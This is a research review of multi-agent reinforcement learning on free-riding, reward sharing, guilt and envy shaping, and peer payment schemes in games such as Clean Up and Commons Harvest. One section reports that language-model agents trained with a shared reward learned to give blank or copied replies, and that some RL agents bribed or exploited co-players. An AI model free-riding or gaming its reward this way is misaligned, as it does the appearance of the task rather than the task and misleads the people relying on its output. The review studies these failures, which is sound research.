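The estimates also depend on how the agents learn. In a second experiment, the researchers took agents that had only ever played alone and trained them in groups without lowering s in steps. Groups with s slightly above the estimated level also learned to cooperate, though more slowly. The estimated level is roughly the point at which groups that have already learned to act selfishly start cooperating. Cooperation may already be in each agent's interest at a higher s.

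In this second experiment, groups trained at the self-interest level did better in both games than groups with a team reward. Willis and colleagues conjecture that a larger personal stake makes credit assignment easier and may reduce laziness. The behaviour they describe doesn't clearly support the part about laziness. The full-time cleaner in Clean Up was specialised rather than lazy, and the team-reward group in Commons Harvest was too active and did worse than a lone harvester would have.

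### How much sharing works best?

Guo and colleagues compared individual reward, team reward (which they call common reward) and three levels of reward exchange in nine games. They describe each level by how much a co-player's reward counts relative to an agent's own. With seven players, a ratio of 0.5 is the same as s = 0.25. The table shows the average group reward for six of the games.

| Game | Individual | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Common |
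|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Commons Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Clean Up, both studies got their best results at s = 0.25. The noise calculation for Commons Harvest helps explain why an intermediate value might do well. If a co-player's apples count half as much as an agent's own, the agent needs about 2.5 times as many episodes as a selfish agent to learn whether a new route gets it more apples, compared with seven times as many under a team reward. Partial sharing can therefore give agents a reason to clean while adding less noise than a team reward.

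Guo and colleagues also attribute the poor result of the common reward to credit assignment. Their common-reward groups cleaned at least as many river tiles as the groups at the best exchange ratio, so they probably lost most of their apples at the harvesting stage, not by neglecting the river. Some agents may still have been idle, since a group total doesn't show who did the work. But all agents in the main runs used the same network, which makes a permanently lazy individual less likely.

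The two studies have conflicting results for Commons Harvest. At s = 0.25, Willis and colleagues' agents earned about as much as they did at any other value, while Guo and colleagues' agents in the open version earned only two-thirds of what they earned with a common reward. The studies used different implementations and training methods, and it isn't clear which difference matters. A sharing ratio that works well in one implementation of Commons Harvest may not work well in another.

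### Lazy agents among language models

Developers now train teams of language models with reinforcement learning and often give every member the same reward for the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of this work, lists free-riding under a shared reward among five recurring failures and calls it a direct counterpart of the older lazy-agent problem.

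The most detailed evidence comes from *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studies ReMA, an existing system for solving mathematical problems. In ReMA, one agent plans and the other does the reasoning. The agents take turns, use the same model with different instructions, and receive the same reward, which depends on the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often gave blank replies or only summarised what the planner had written.

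To measure this, the researchers blocked the model from attending to one agent's message and checked how much the next message changed. A small change meant the message had little influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew. Accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH500 went from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it, a difference of only three problems, so the loss of influence is the stronger evidence. However, a misleading message can also have a large influence, so influence doesn't show that a message was useful.

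Zhang and colleagues identified a cause in ReMA's training formula that is unrelated to free-riding on a teammate's work. The formula divided each conversation's contribution by its number of turns, to stop long conversations from dominating. If two conversations earn the same reward, one in two turns and the other in six, each turn of the shorter one gets three times the weight. Other things being equal, training therefore favours whatever behaviour ended the conversation sooner. Early in training, conversations with blank or copied replies were shorter, so the formula reinforced them.

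Removing the division helped but did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore also rewarded messages for their influence, averaged over similar messages to reduce the effect of wording, and trained the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work when a fresh start would help. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on seven mathematical tests rose from 52.0% for ReMA to 58.4%. A single agent trained in the ordinary way scored 55.1%, better than ReMA but worse than the corrected team. When the researchers restored the division or removed the influence reward, accuracy fell on all four tests in this comparison. Some of these tests are small, and on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, each change lowered the score by only two problems.

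These agents shared a network, which had helped against laziness in Fetch but didn't prevent it here. This is presumably because the instructions told the model which role it was playing, so it could learn to work in one role and do little in the other.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) adapted difference rewards to language models in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. They trained a "Thinker", which writes out reasoning, with a "Solver", which gives the final answer. The Solver also answered each question without the Thinker's help, and the Thinker was rewarded for the improvement it made, so a Thinker that contributed nothing useful earned nothing. The Solver needed a different signal, because removing the Solver leaves no answer to compare.

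In Li and colleagues' main comparison, this raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward for all four models. Results elsewhere were mixed. On AMC23, another competition set, one model improved from 20% to 35%, while another fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also used more computation than the shared-reward runs. Higher accuracy doesn't by itself show that the Thinker contributed more.

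Two further papers, *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) and *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), propose assigning credit by Shapley values, which give none to an agent that never affects the result. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses them for teams that combine their members' claims into one list, and shows that they cannot correct a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing. If the score only counts the true findings in the list, adding any claim with some chance of being true raises the expected score. If a false claim lowers the score as much as a true one raises it, adding a claim raises the expected score only when the claim is more likely true than false.

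### When idleness is a failure to learn, and when it pays

Selfish behaviour can also come from a failure to learn. Willis and colleagues found an example in a third game, the five-player Externality Mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the player who eats it, while a green one gives 2 points divided among all five, so the eater gets only 0.4. But eating a green mushroom makes more green ones grow, and everyone benefits when others eat those later, so green mushrooms are the better choice even for a selfish player. PPO agents placed directly in the five-player game almost always ate red ones, because the benefit of the green ones came too late for them to connect it with their actions. Agents that began alone, where a green mushroom was worth the full 2 points, learned to eat green ones and continued as more players joined. Reward sharing slightly lowered the scores of this second group,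 though the first group's behaviour alone might have suggested that the game needed it.

Gift Refinement is harder to interpret. Agents collect tokens worth 1 point each, and a token triples when its owner gives it away. Guo and colleagues think the incentive to free-ride is particularly strong in this game, because the group's reward fell steeply when rewards were not fully shared. Yet at a ratio of 0.5, an agent that gives away a token loses 1 point but gains 1.5 in training reward from the recipient's 3 points. This calculation ignores delays and the limit on how many tokens an agent can hold, but it suggests that difficulty in learning to give may have held agents back as much as the incentive to keep their tokens.

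Reward shaping can also give agents an incentive to be idle. Guo and colleagues tested agents with a social value orientation of 90°, whose target is for the others to have all the reward. In the open version of Commons Harvest, groups of these agents earned 255 points, compared with 420 for groups with a common reward, and left more apples unpicked. Guo and colleagues explain that such agents may leave apples for others and, in extreme cases, pick none. Better credit assignment would not help, because picking an apple moves an agent further from its target.

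When an agent idles because it hasn't learned to contribute, the most promising remedies make the effect of its actions easier to see. Value decomposition, difference rewards and Shapley values do this by dividing up the credit, and a gradual curriculum does it by starting with an easier version of the task. Correcting the training formula, as Zhang and colleagues did, also addresses this failure to learn. When an agent idles because doing so earns it more reward, its reward has to change, through a method such as reward exchange, a guilt penalty or a reward for cleaning.

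Under reward exchange, lowering s strengthens the incentive to contribute but also adds more noise from the other agents to the learning signal. If agents contribute too little, a designer who assumes they are still too selfish may lower s further and make learning even harder.

None of the credit-assignment methods gives a selfish newcomer a reason to contribute. In the five-player game, a selfish player gains 0.4 by free-riding, which is already clear from its own reward. Better credit assignment would only help it learn to free-ride sooner.

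## Do selfish co-players exploit agents trained to be prosocial or fair?

In the five-player game, a selfish player earned more by free-riding among four players that shared their reward, and the four kept contributing. Experiments with learning agents have come close to testing for this effect, but they rarely report what shaped and selfish agents each earned when they played together.

The conclusions a study can support also depend on when its shaped agents met selfish ones. When both kinds learn together, the selfish agents can learn to exploit the shaped ones, but the shaped ones can also learn to stop cooperating. When shaped agents finish learning before a selfish agent arrives, they can respond only in ways they have already learned. When they never meet a selfish agent, the results show how a group divides work and reward among its members but provide little evidence about exploitation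 by outsiders.

### Guilt and envy in Clean Up and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Clean Up and in Harvest, their version of Commons Harvest. The agents learned with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which many copies of an agent play in parallel while it learns a policy and an estimate of expected reward. Each agent saw a small area of the map around itself and the running record of every player's reward. The researchers tested guilt and envy separately, varying how many of the five agents had the guilt or envy term. The others trained on their own reward alone, so shaped and selfish agents learned together from the start.

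In Clean Up, when all five agents had guilt, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more than a selfish group. Envy had no such benefit. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the quickest way for a guilty agent to reduce its penalty, because it provides apples for the others to eat. An envious agent can fine the players ahead of it, but that doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

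Guilt stopped working when too few agents had it. The paper describes the requirement as a large proportion of the group in one place and as a homogeneous guilty population in another. The researchers infer from this requirement that guilty agents are exploitable, but, as in the five-player game, the guilty agents may instead have stopped cooperating. A simple model in the paper's supplement also suggests this explanation, since guilt there has less effect when fewer players cooperate.

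Mixed groups could also have failed because nobody learned to clean. Delaying the guilt penalty removed its benefit in Clean Up, which suggests that guilt works partly by giving agents an early signal that helps them learn to clean. In a group with only one or two guilty agents, few agents receive that signal, so the group may never learn to keep the river clean. The paper's measures (total reward, equality, sustainability and the amount of waste cleaned) describe the group as a whole. Separate figures for guilty and selfish agents would have helped to distinguish this explanation from the other two, that selfish agents exploited the guilty ones or that the guilty ones gave up.

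A smaller experiment in the supplement shows more directly that guilt can make an agent give up reward. Two players were in separate rooms, with all the apples in the first player's room. That player could press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other. Pressing it could only reduce the first player's extrinsic reward, so selfish agents had no reason to press it and did not. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often. The recipient could not influence the gift, so the experiment shows generosity but does not show that a co-player can learn to exploit it.

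The results in Harvest were nearly the opposite. Guilt helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. Envy helped much more, and it worked when only one agent in five had it. The envious agent did this by fining the others. In both games, a successful fine takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target, while a miss takes no points from either.

The formula gives an envious agent an incentive to fine. Suppose the agent's running record is 4 points behind one co-player's and level with the other three. With an envy weight of 5, its penalty at that step is 5/4 × 4 = 5. If it fines the player in front, that player drops far behind. The envious agent loses 1 point, which leaves it 1 point behind each of the other three, so its penalty is now 5/4 × 3 = 3.75. It gives up 1 point to reduce its penalty by 1.25, and it will save more at later steps because the records fade slowly.

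A player who strips a patch of apples immediately gets ahead of the others, so it is likely to be fined soon afterwards. That gives a selfish learner an immediate reason to hold back, whereas the loss from slower regrowth comes much later. Delaying the envy signal prevented effective policing. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that co-players who keep away from the policing agent may harvest more sustainably as a side effect.

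This is the best evidence in the paper that a shaped agent can compete with selfish learners, but the method is very wasteful. Each hit destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and the paper reports that huge amounts of the group's resources went on fines. It doesn't report whether the envious agent itself came out ahead. The others may have benefited from its policing without contributing to it, which would be a form of free-riding, but they also received the fines.

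Envy can also harm players who have done nothing selfish. In another two-room experiment, one player started with twice as many apples as the other. The player with fewer could press a button that removed all the uncollected apples from the richer player's room, but gained none by doing so. Envious agents pressed the button, even though the richer player had not taken anything from anyone.

### One prosocial agent with a selfish partner

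Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked whether a designer who controls only one agent can benefit from training it to increase its partner's reward as well as its own. They studied the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if both hunt, and foraging, which is safe. A prosocial agent maximised the average of the two players' rewards, and its partner could be selfish.

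The table compares a Stag Hunt with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In the Stag Hunt, hunting counts as cooperating and foraging as defecting. The Stag Hunt rewards come from Peysakhovich and Lerer, who varied the penalty for hunting alone, and the table uses −2 as an example. The Prisoner's Dilemma rewards come from *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023).

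| What the players do | Stag Hunt: prosocial agent, partner | Prisoner's Dilemma: prosocial agent, partner |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Only the prosocial agent cooperates | −2, 1 | 0, 5 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 1, −2 | 5, 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A selfish player in this Stag Hunt should hunt only if it thinks there is at least a 75% chance that its partner will hunt too. Two cautious learners can therefore settle on foraging, even though both would earn more by hunting. A prosocial agent also counts the harm it would do by leaving its partner to hunt alone, which lowers its threshold to 37.5%. Because it is more willing to hunt, its partner learns from experience that hunting is worthwhile. Both then earn 2, so caring about the partner raises the agent's own reward.

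Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, in a simple model of learning, making either player more prosocial increases the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting together. When they trained pairs of agents from random starting policies in the simple game, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. In groups of five, the result depended on who could influence whom. On a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted, but a single prosocial agent had little effect when all five were connected. In a game where the player who made the least effort determined the outcome, coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial.

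They also tested two-player video games. Making one player prosocial raised that player's own payoff in a game where players could wait for plants to mature. A young plant gave 1 point to the player who picked it, and a mature one gave 2 points to both players. The payoff rose little in a version of the Stag Hunt where the stag chased the nearest player. Agents exploring at random usually met the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learned to avoid it.

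The selfish partners in these experiments learned alongside the prosocial agents, so the results show that a shaped agent can benefit when paired with a selfish learner. But a selfish partner in a Stag Hunt has no reason to defect against a cooperator, because it earns 2 by joining the hunt and only 1 by foraging.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same partner earns 5 by defecting against a cooperator and 3 by cooperating. The prosocial agent still cooperates, because cooperating raises the average reward from 2.5 to 3 when its partner cooperates and from 1 to 2.5 when its partner defects. The selfish partner learns to defect, and the prosocial agent earns 0, when it would have earned 1 if both had been selfish. The partner's ability to learn, which led to cooperation in the Stag Hunt, now leads to exploitation. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent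 in a social dilemma. The same risk exists in Clean Up once enough others are cleaning.

They add that an agent should play selfishly if its partner won't adapt. An agent that keeps hunting beside a partner that always forages earns −2, when it could earn 1 by foraging. With the rewards in the table, however, the forager earns 1 either way, so it gains nothing from the hunter's loss. A poor result for the shaped agent would therefore show a failure to coordinate, not exploitation.

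Madhushani and colleagues came closer to testing what selfish agents learn from prosocial ones. They trained agents with different social value orientations, froze their policies, and then trained a selfish agent against them. The games were longer versions of the Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, in which players gathered resources that represented cooperation or defection before interacting. The selfish agent learned to adjust its behaviour to its co-player in the Stag Hunt and Chicken, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it learned a single policy that it used with everyone.

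That policy was presumably defection, since defecting earns more in each encounter unless the co-player retaliates later. It also did poorly against unfamiliar co-players, some of which played tit-for-tat, answering defection with defection. The experiment suggests that practice with prosocial co-players doesn't teach a selfish agent to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Because the shaped agents had stopped learning, the experiment can't show whether they would have learned to protect themselves.

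### Who earns what when preferences differ

McKee and colleagues studied social value orientation in larger populations. Each population had 30 agents, and five of them, chosen at random, played in each episode. In uniform populations, all agents had the same target of 0° (selfish), 45° (equal rewards) or 90° (all reward to others). In mixed populations, the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°. The table gives results for Clean Up, with standard deviations in brackets.

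| Population | Total reward of the group | Equality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | −9.9 (11.7) | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 1.1 (2.1) | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 563.8 (235.2) | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 6.3 (7.1) | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 318.5 (335.0) | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,938.5 (560.6) | 0.87 |

The equality scores mean little when the group earned almost nothing. Agents that all aimed for equal rewards failed to keep the river clean, possibly because rewards can be nearly equal even when everyone earns very little.

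The uniform altruists did better, but most of them worked for the group while a few collected the apples, as in Commons Harvest. The mixed population with an average of 75° earned more than three times as much and shared it more evenly. Its less altruistic members were more willing to collect apples, which may have made it easier to divide the work. In Commons Harvest, the uniform altruists earned more than any mixed population, although earnings were much more equal in the mixed populations with an average of 75°.

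To find out which agents did the work, McKee and colleagues examined one mixed population in each game over 100 episodes, with targets averaging 75° (standard deviation 7.5°) in both. Agents with higher targets cleaned more and were more likely to leave for the river while they could still see apples. They also earned less relative to their co-players. In Clean Up, each extra degree in an agent's target was associated with about two extra degrees in the angle that describes how reward was actually divided. On this trend, if one agent earned as much as its co-players did on average, the co-players of an agent with a target 5° higher would earn about 45% more than it did.

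This is the clearest evidence in these studies that more altruistic agents bear more of the burden, but it doesn't establish exploitation. The agents that benefited were still strongly prosocial, and around two-thirds of the targets would have been between 67.5° and 82.5°. The altruistic agents may also have earned more than they would have in a more selfish population, where agents in Clean Up earned almost nothing. A researcher would have to replace the less altruistic agents and compare everyone's extrinsic reward to find out whether they gained by making the others worse off.

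The populations with low average targets must have included some nearly selfish agents, but these trained with the rest, and there was no separate test with selfish newcomers. McKee and colleagues report that, in uniform populations, agents who specialise in the group's chores keep doing them however much the group's membership changes. This suggests a weakness, since a selfish newcomer would benefit from such habits. But in these experiments, the changing co-players all came from the same population and had the same target.

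More recently, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) found similar inequality without selfish agents. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, they trained agents that estimate how others are doing instead of observing their rewards. They compared these with agents that observed the true rewards, using inequity aversion, social value orientation and a simple preference for others to do well. The configurations with the highest total reward often left one agent with almost nothing. In Commons Harvest, observing the true rewards increased the group's total, but nearly all of the increase went to one agent.

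Mohamed and colleagues partly addressed this with a record, kept across episodes, that gives less weight to the gains of agents that have been ahead. They tested it in Escape Room, where some agents have to lose reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave. Agents shared the task when the record was used, whereas without it the same agents always pulled the lever. An agent can end up doing most of the work even in a group with no selfish members, so finding one overworked agent after a selfish newcomer joins does not by itself show that the newcomer caused it.

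### When equal rewards are the wrong target

The penalties for inequality are based on the assumption that a difference in reward is a sign of selfish behavior, which makes sense only if players who behave alike can earn about the same. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) describe two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction and receives five extra years whatever happens. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three, so the betrayer would look like the victim if only their sentences were compared.

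To test the problem in learning agents, the researchers created unequal versions of two games. In Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. In Harvest, ten agents collect apples and can zap one another with a beam that removes the target for 25 steps. In one version of each game, half the agents earned 0.5 per item and the other half earned 1.5. In others, rewards were equal, but some agents had a wider beam or could affect which coins appeared. The researchers compared selfish agents with agents that were inequity-averse or had a social value orientation of 45°, and ran each experiment ten times.

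In Harvest, a target reward angle of 45° penalizes both low-reward and high-reward agents even when all ten agents cooperate perfectly and pick apples at the same rate. For every 0.5 points that a low-reward agent earns, its co-players earn an average of 1.06, so its reward angle is about 65°. For a high-reward agent, the angle is about 32°. To reach equal rewards, the low-reward agents would have to pick three times as many apples as the others.

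With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received large penalties for being behind and eventually stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. With social value orientation, the low-reward agents zapped the high-reward ones. Demir and colleagues infer this because both types fired equally often but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Zapping a richer player reduces the difference in reward, so the shaping encouraged attacks on players who may have been cooperating.

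The incentives explain the zapping better than the inactivity. A low-reward agent that picks an apple gains 0.5 points and also reduces its envy penalty, so envy gives it no reason to stop picking. However, its penalty depends heavily on what nine other agents earn, and the envy weight in this experiment was 3. The penalty may have varied so much that the agent couldn't detect the small benefit of picking an apple. Its inactivity would then be a failure to learn, similar to the problem of lazy agents under a team reward.

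All ten agents in the group had the same inequity aversion. The high-reward agents did better because the shaping had failed their co-players, which stopped competing for apples and lost reward as a result. This could look like exploitation in a table of extrinsic rewards, but the remedy would be to correct the comparison between the agents.

Demir and colleagues propose three changes. The most important for this problem is to rescale each agent's running reward from 0 to 1, based on the lowest and highest values that agent has had. The prisoner who betrays a silent partner then scores 1 and the partner scores 0, despite the extra five years. The second change gives each type of agent its own penalty weight, so that agents with more influence on the game can face stronger social pressure. The third lets agents learn about others' rewards from nearby players instead of observing everyone at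 all times.

With all three changes, agents of both types stayed active in the unequal version of Harvest, and high-reward agents no longer spent more time out of the game than low-reward ones. In Coins, original inequity aversion produced only partial cooperation, while the revised version led both agents to collect only their own coins. The researchers tested the three changes together against the original methods and tuned weights for the different types of agent, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the new way of comparing rewards.

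That comparison could also hide free-riding. Suppose one player in Clean Up has always stayed in the orchard and earned a steady 90 points per episode, while another has always done most of the cleaning and earned a steady 30. Once their running rewards have settled, both are near the top of their own range, so the revised formula finds little difference between them. It would not distinguish a disadvantage caused by other players' free-riding from one caused by the rules of the game. Demir and colleagues never placed selfish agents among their shaped ones, so their experiments don't show whether an agent that had always free-ridden could escape the penalties.

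## Can agents exploit payments meant to reward cooperation?

In the experiments so far, a designer built each agent's concern for others into its training reward. Peer incentivisation instead lets agents reward one another during play. These payments can depend on what the recipient does, whereas under binding reward exchange an agent gives away a fixed share of whatever it earns. A player in the orchard could therefore reward whoever cleans the river and stop when the cleaning stops.

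Either side can lose from such payments. A recipient can take them and contribute little, or a payer can steer a recipient into work that leaves it worse off than if nobody had offered to pay.

### Three ways to pay

Lupu and Precup's gifting (2020) gives agents an extra action that gives other agents a positive reward. Phan, Sommer and colleagues tested two versions in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), one where the giver loses what the others gain and one where gifts come from a separate budget that refills. Neither version requires the recipient to do anything in return. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents using either version ended up defecting on each other, just as selfish learners did.

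*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), which gives each agent a second function that decides how much to reward each co-player for what it has just done. The recipients update their policies on their game reward plus these payments. The payer then adjusts its payments according to how the recipients' changed behaviour affects its own game reward. It therefore learns to pay for behaviour that benefits itself, whether or not that behaviour benefits the recipient.

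Papers differ on what LIO costs the payer. According to *D3C* (2020), a paper on another method of mixing agents' rewards, the payer's training objective includes a penalty for giving, intended to keep the budget roughly balanced. Phan and colleagues list LIO among the methods that don't subtract payments from the payer's reward. In their tests, they gave the cost a weight of only 0.001, so payers had little reason to limit their payments.

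Phan and colleagues' method, MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), uses tokens of a fixed size x. At each step, an agent checks whether its situation is at least as good as it expected, counting both its latest reward and its new estimate of future reward. If so, it thanks all its neighbours with a token worth x. Each neighbour makes the same check on its own situation, with the token included, and answers with +x if the result is satisfactory and −x if not. The agent then trains on

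game reward + largest token received + lowest answer received

An agent loses no reward by sending a token, but a negative answer lowers its training reward. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens change the game by adding reward to the system.

| Method | Who pays | Cost to the giver | How a recipient could collect without cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifting | Any agent that chooses the gift action | The full gift, or nothing if a separate budget covers it | Keep the gift and carry on as before |
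| LIO | Any agent whose learned function assigns a reward | A training penalty, which may be small | Stop working and collect until the payer adjusts |
| MATE | Any agent doing at least as well as it expected | Nothing, unless a neighbour answers with a penalty | Stay near agents that are doing well |

### Working for a payer that stops paying

Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, examined what happens when LIO agents stop paying. It defines the exploitation of an agent as

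max(0, return without payments − return with payments)

An agent's loss under LIO can be measured by taking what it earns when all agents learn selfishly and independently, then subtracting its total game reward and incentives when they all use LIO. A positive value means the agent would have done better without the scheme, but it doesn't show that a co-player gained or that the agent kept cooperating.

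The main experiment used a two-player version of Escape Room, in which agents move between a starting place, a lever and a door. An agent loses 1 point for moving, unless it goes to the door while the other is at the lever, which earns it a reward. Chelărescu lowered that reward from 10 to 1.1. With this smaller reward, independent learners ended up staying at the start and scoring 0.

With LIO, one agent collected the reward at the door while the other kept going to the lever, even after the payments stopped. The agent at the lever scored below 0. Chelărescu explains that a payer learns to reduce its payments as long as the recipient's behaviour stays the same. By then, the recipient almost always goes to the lever, so it probably has few chances to discover that it would now do better by staying put.

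In this version of the game, the range of fair payments is very narrow. The agent at the lever needs at least 1 point to cover its loss, and the agent at the door gains nothing if it pays more than 1.1. The original reward of 10 gives the agents far more to divide, but the thesis's measure cannot detect exploitation in that version. Independent learners both go to the door and lose 1 point each. An unpaid agent at the lever also loses 1 point, so its measured exploitation would be zero even if its partner kept all 10 points.

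To prevent this exploitation, Chelărescu gave agents an extra action that discards incoming payments, though the sender still loses the amount sent. This stopped the exploitation but also the cooperation, and both agents stayed at the start. Refusing payments can keep an agent from being drawn into unprofitable work, but it doesn't help an agent that is already working unpaid and needs to learn to stop. Chelărescu suggests that future recipients should anticipate how accepting a payment will change their own behaviour, much as LIO payers already anticipate how their payments will change the recipient's.

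### Paying too much, or for the wrong thing

In Chelărescu's two-player version of Clean Up, the agent that cleaned finished with about 100 points, while the agent that picked apples and paid the cleaner finished with about −60. Independent learners earned about 5 each. When the payer tried to lower its payments, the cleaner stopped cleaning.

If the cleaner picked no apples, these totals imply that the payer picked about 40 and paid out about 100. The payer then appears to be the exploited agent, although counting only apples would suggest that the cleaner was. The payer may have overpaid because its training penalty counted payments at less than their full value, but the thesis does not test this explanation.

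LIO's earlier success in Clean Up is also hard to interpret. *D3C* reports that Yang and colleagues used a restricted version in which apples grew back quickly and agents could face only one way. In *D3C*'s experiments, ordinary selfish learners trained in that version also achieved close to the best possible group reward.

With MATE, large tokens can reward idleness. Phan and colleagues tested 12 agents in Harvest. They conclude that when a token was worth as much as four apples, most agents no longer had enough incentive to collect apples, because exchanging tokens while doing nothing brought more reward. Agents with no neighbours in view could not receive tokens and tended to harvest greedily.

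Large tokens can also reward agents for tolerating harm. In Phan and colleagues' version of Coins, an agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects. If the coin is a neighbour's colour, the neighbour loses 2 points, leaving aside what either agent expects to earn later.

| Token size | Neighbour's reward with the token | Neighbour's answer | Taker's training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 + 1 = −1 | −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
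| 2 | −2 + 2 = 0 | +2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

With the larger token, the neighbour's complaint rewards the taker, even though the neighbour has still lost 2 points in the game itself. In the four-player version, Phan and colleagues found that with tokens above 1, a single agent often "bribed" the others to move away so that it could collect the coins itself. The agent loses no reward of its own by sending these tokens.

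MATE was also tested with one agent that broke its rules. In one version, the agent ignored the protocol and learned from its game reward. In the other two, it still benefited from tokens but avoided penalties, either by sending no tokens of its own or by ignoring the answers. With four agents in Coins, all three deviations made the group less cooperative, though it still did better than selfish learners. With 12 agents in Harvest, none of the deviations had a noticeable effect.

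Phan and colleagues reported group measures but no separate scores for the agent that broke the rules. Their results therefore show how well the group withstood that agent, but not whether it gained by breaking the rules.

### Leaving others to pay

Everyone benefits when a payment or punishment brings about cooperation, but only the agent that pays or punishes gives up reward to do it. An agent can therefore cooperate but leave enforcement to others, which researchers call second-order free-riding. The selfish agents in Harvest may have benefited in this way when one envious agent gave up reward to fine players who took too many apples.

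Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, analysed the problem in a ten-player public goods game. As in the five-player game, each contributor gives up 1 unit of reward and adds 3 to the shared pot. Players can also sit out for a guaranteed reward of 1 instead of a share of the pot, or become punishers, who contribute and also penalise defectors. Each punisher gives up a further 0.35 times the proportion of defectors, and each defector loses twice the proportion of punishers.

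Suppose there are four punishers, four ordinary contributors and two defectors. A contributor earns 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4. If it defected, it would earn 3 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.3, so the threat of punishment is enough to keep it contributing. But each punisher earns 0.07 less than a contributor and would earn more if it stopped punishing. If one stops, only three punishers remain, and a contributor can earn 1.5 by defecting.

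Dong and colleagues showed that punishing does worse than contributing without punishing whenever others might defect. In their calculations, no starting mixture of strategies led to lasting cooperation unless punishers also penalised contributors who failed to punish. With that added penalty, some mixtures did.

Their own solution uses homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to associate with one another. They encouraged players who behaved alike in the game to reward and punish alike. In the public goods game, they converted whichever group was smaller, contributors or punishers, to the other group's strategy with a probability of 0.2. This also made lasting cooperation possible from some starting mixtures. It helps only when punishers already outnumber contributors, because otherwise it turns punishers into ordinary contributors.

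The researchers then trained agents in Clean Up, with groups of three, five and ten, and in Harvest. Each agent learned separately how to act and when to reward or punish others. Giving an incentive reduced the agent's own reward by a tenth of the incentive's size. An additional training term encouraged agents with similar recent harvesting and cleaning to give similar incentives. Agents trained this way learned stable cooperation after about 5 million steps. LIO learned to cooperate in Clean Up with three agents but was less effective in larger groups.

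Second-order free-riding appeared early in one five-player run of Clean Up, when one agent learned to reward the cleaners while others harvested apples without paying them. The group's reward rose and fell. Later, all three harvesters paid the two cleaners. Without the homophily term, groups of five and ten agents did worse than with any other method tested, including ordinary selfish learning.

Agents could also misuse payments by trading them. When Dong and colleagues let agents count the incentives they received while learning whom to reward, the agents learned to reward one another excessively, regardless of behavior. The final method therefore ignores received incentives when training agents to choose whom to reward.

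All agents in these groups had the homophily term. A selfish harvester without it would still have a reason to let the others pay the cleaners. The experiments measured the group's total reward, so they do not show how much such an agent could gain.

### Payments that scale with the game

A fixed payment can also fail because the game's rewards change. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, proposed DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange) to solve this problem. As in MATE, an agent contacts its neighbours when it is doing at least as well as it expected, but it sends them its latest reward instead of a fixed token. Each neighbour replies with the difference

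d = neighbour's average reward − sender's latest reward

The sender adds d to its training reward, and the neighbour subtracts d from its own. With several neighbours, each agent uses the lowest difference. A defector that has just earned more than its neighbour's average therefore receives a penalty, and the neighbour receives a corresponding bonus.

In the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. The table shows a player's training reward once behaviour has settled, first with these numbers and then with all game rewards multiplied by ten.

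| Training reward | If the other cooperates: cooperate / defect | If the other defects: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| No payments | −1 / 0 | −3 / −2 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 1 / −1 | −2 / −2 |
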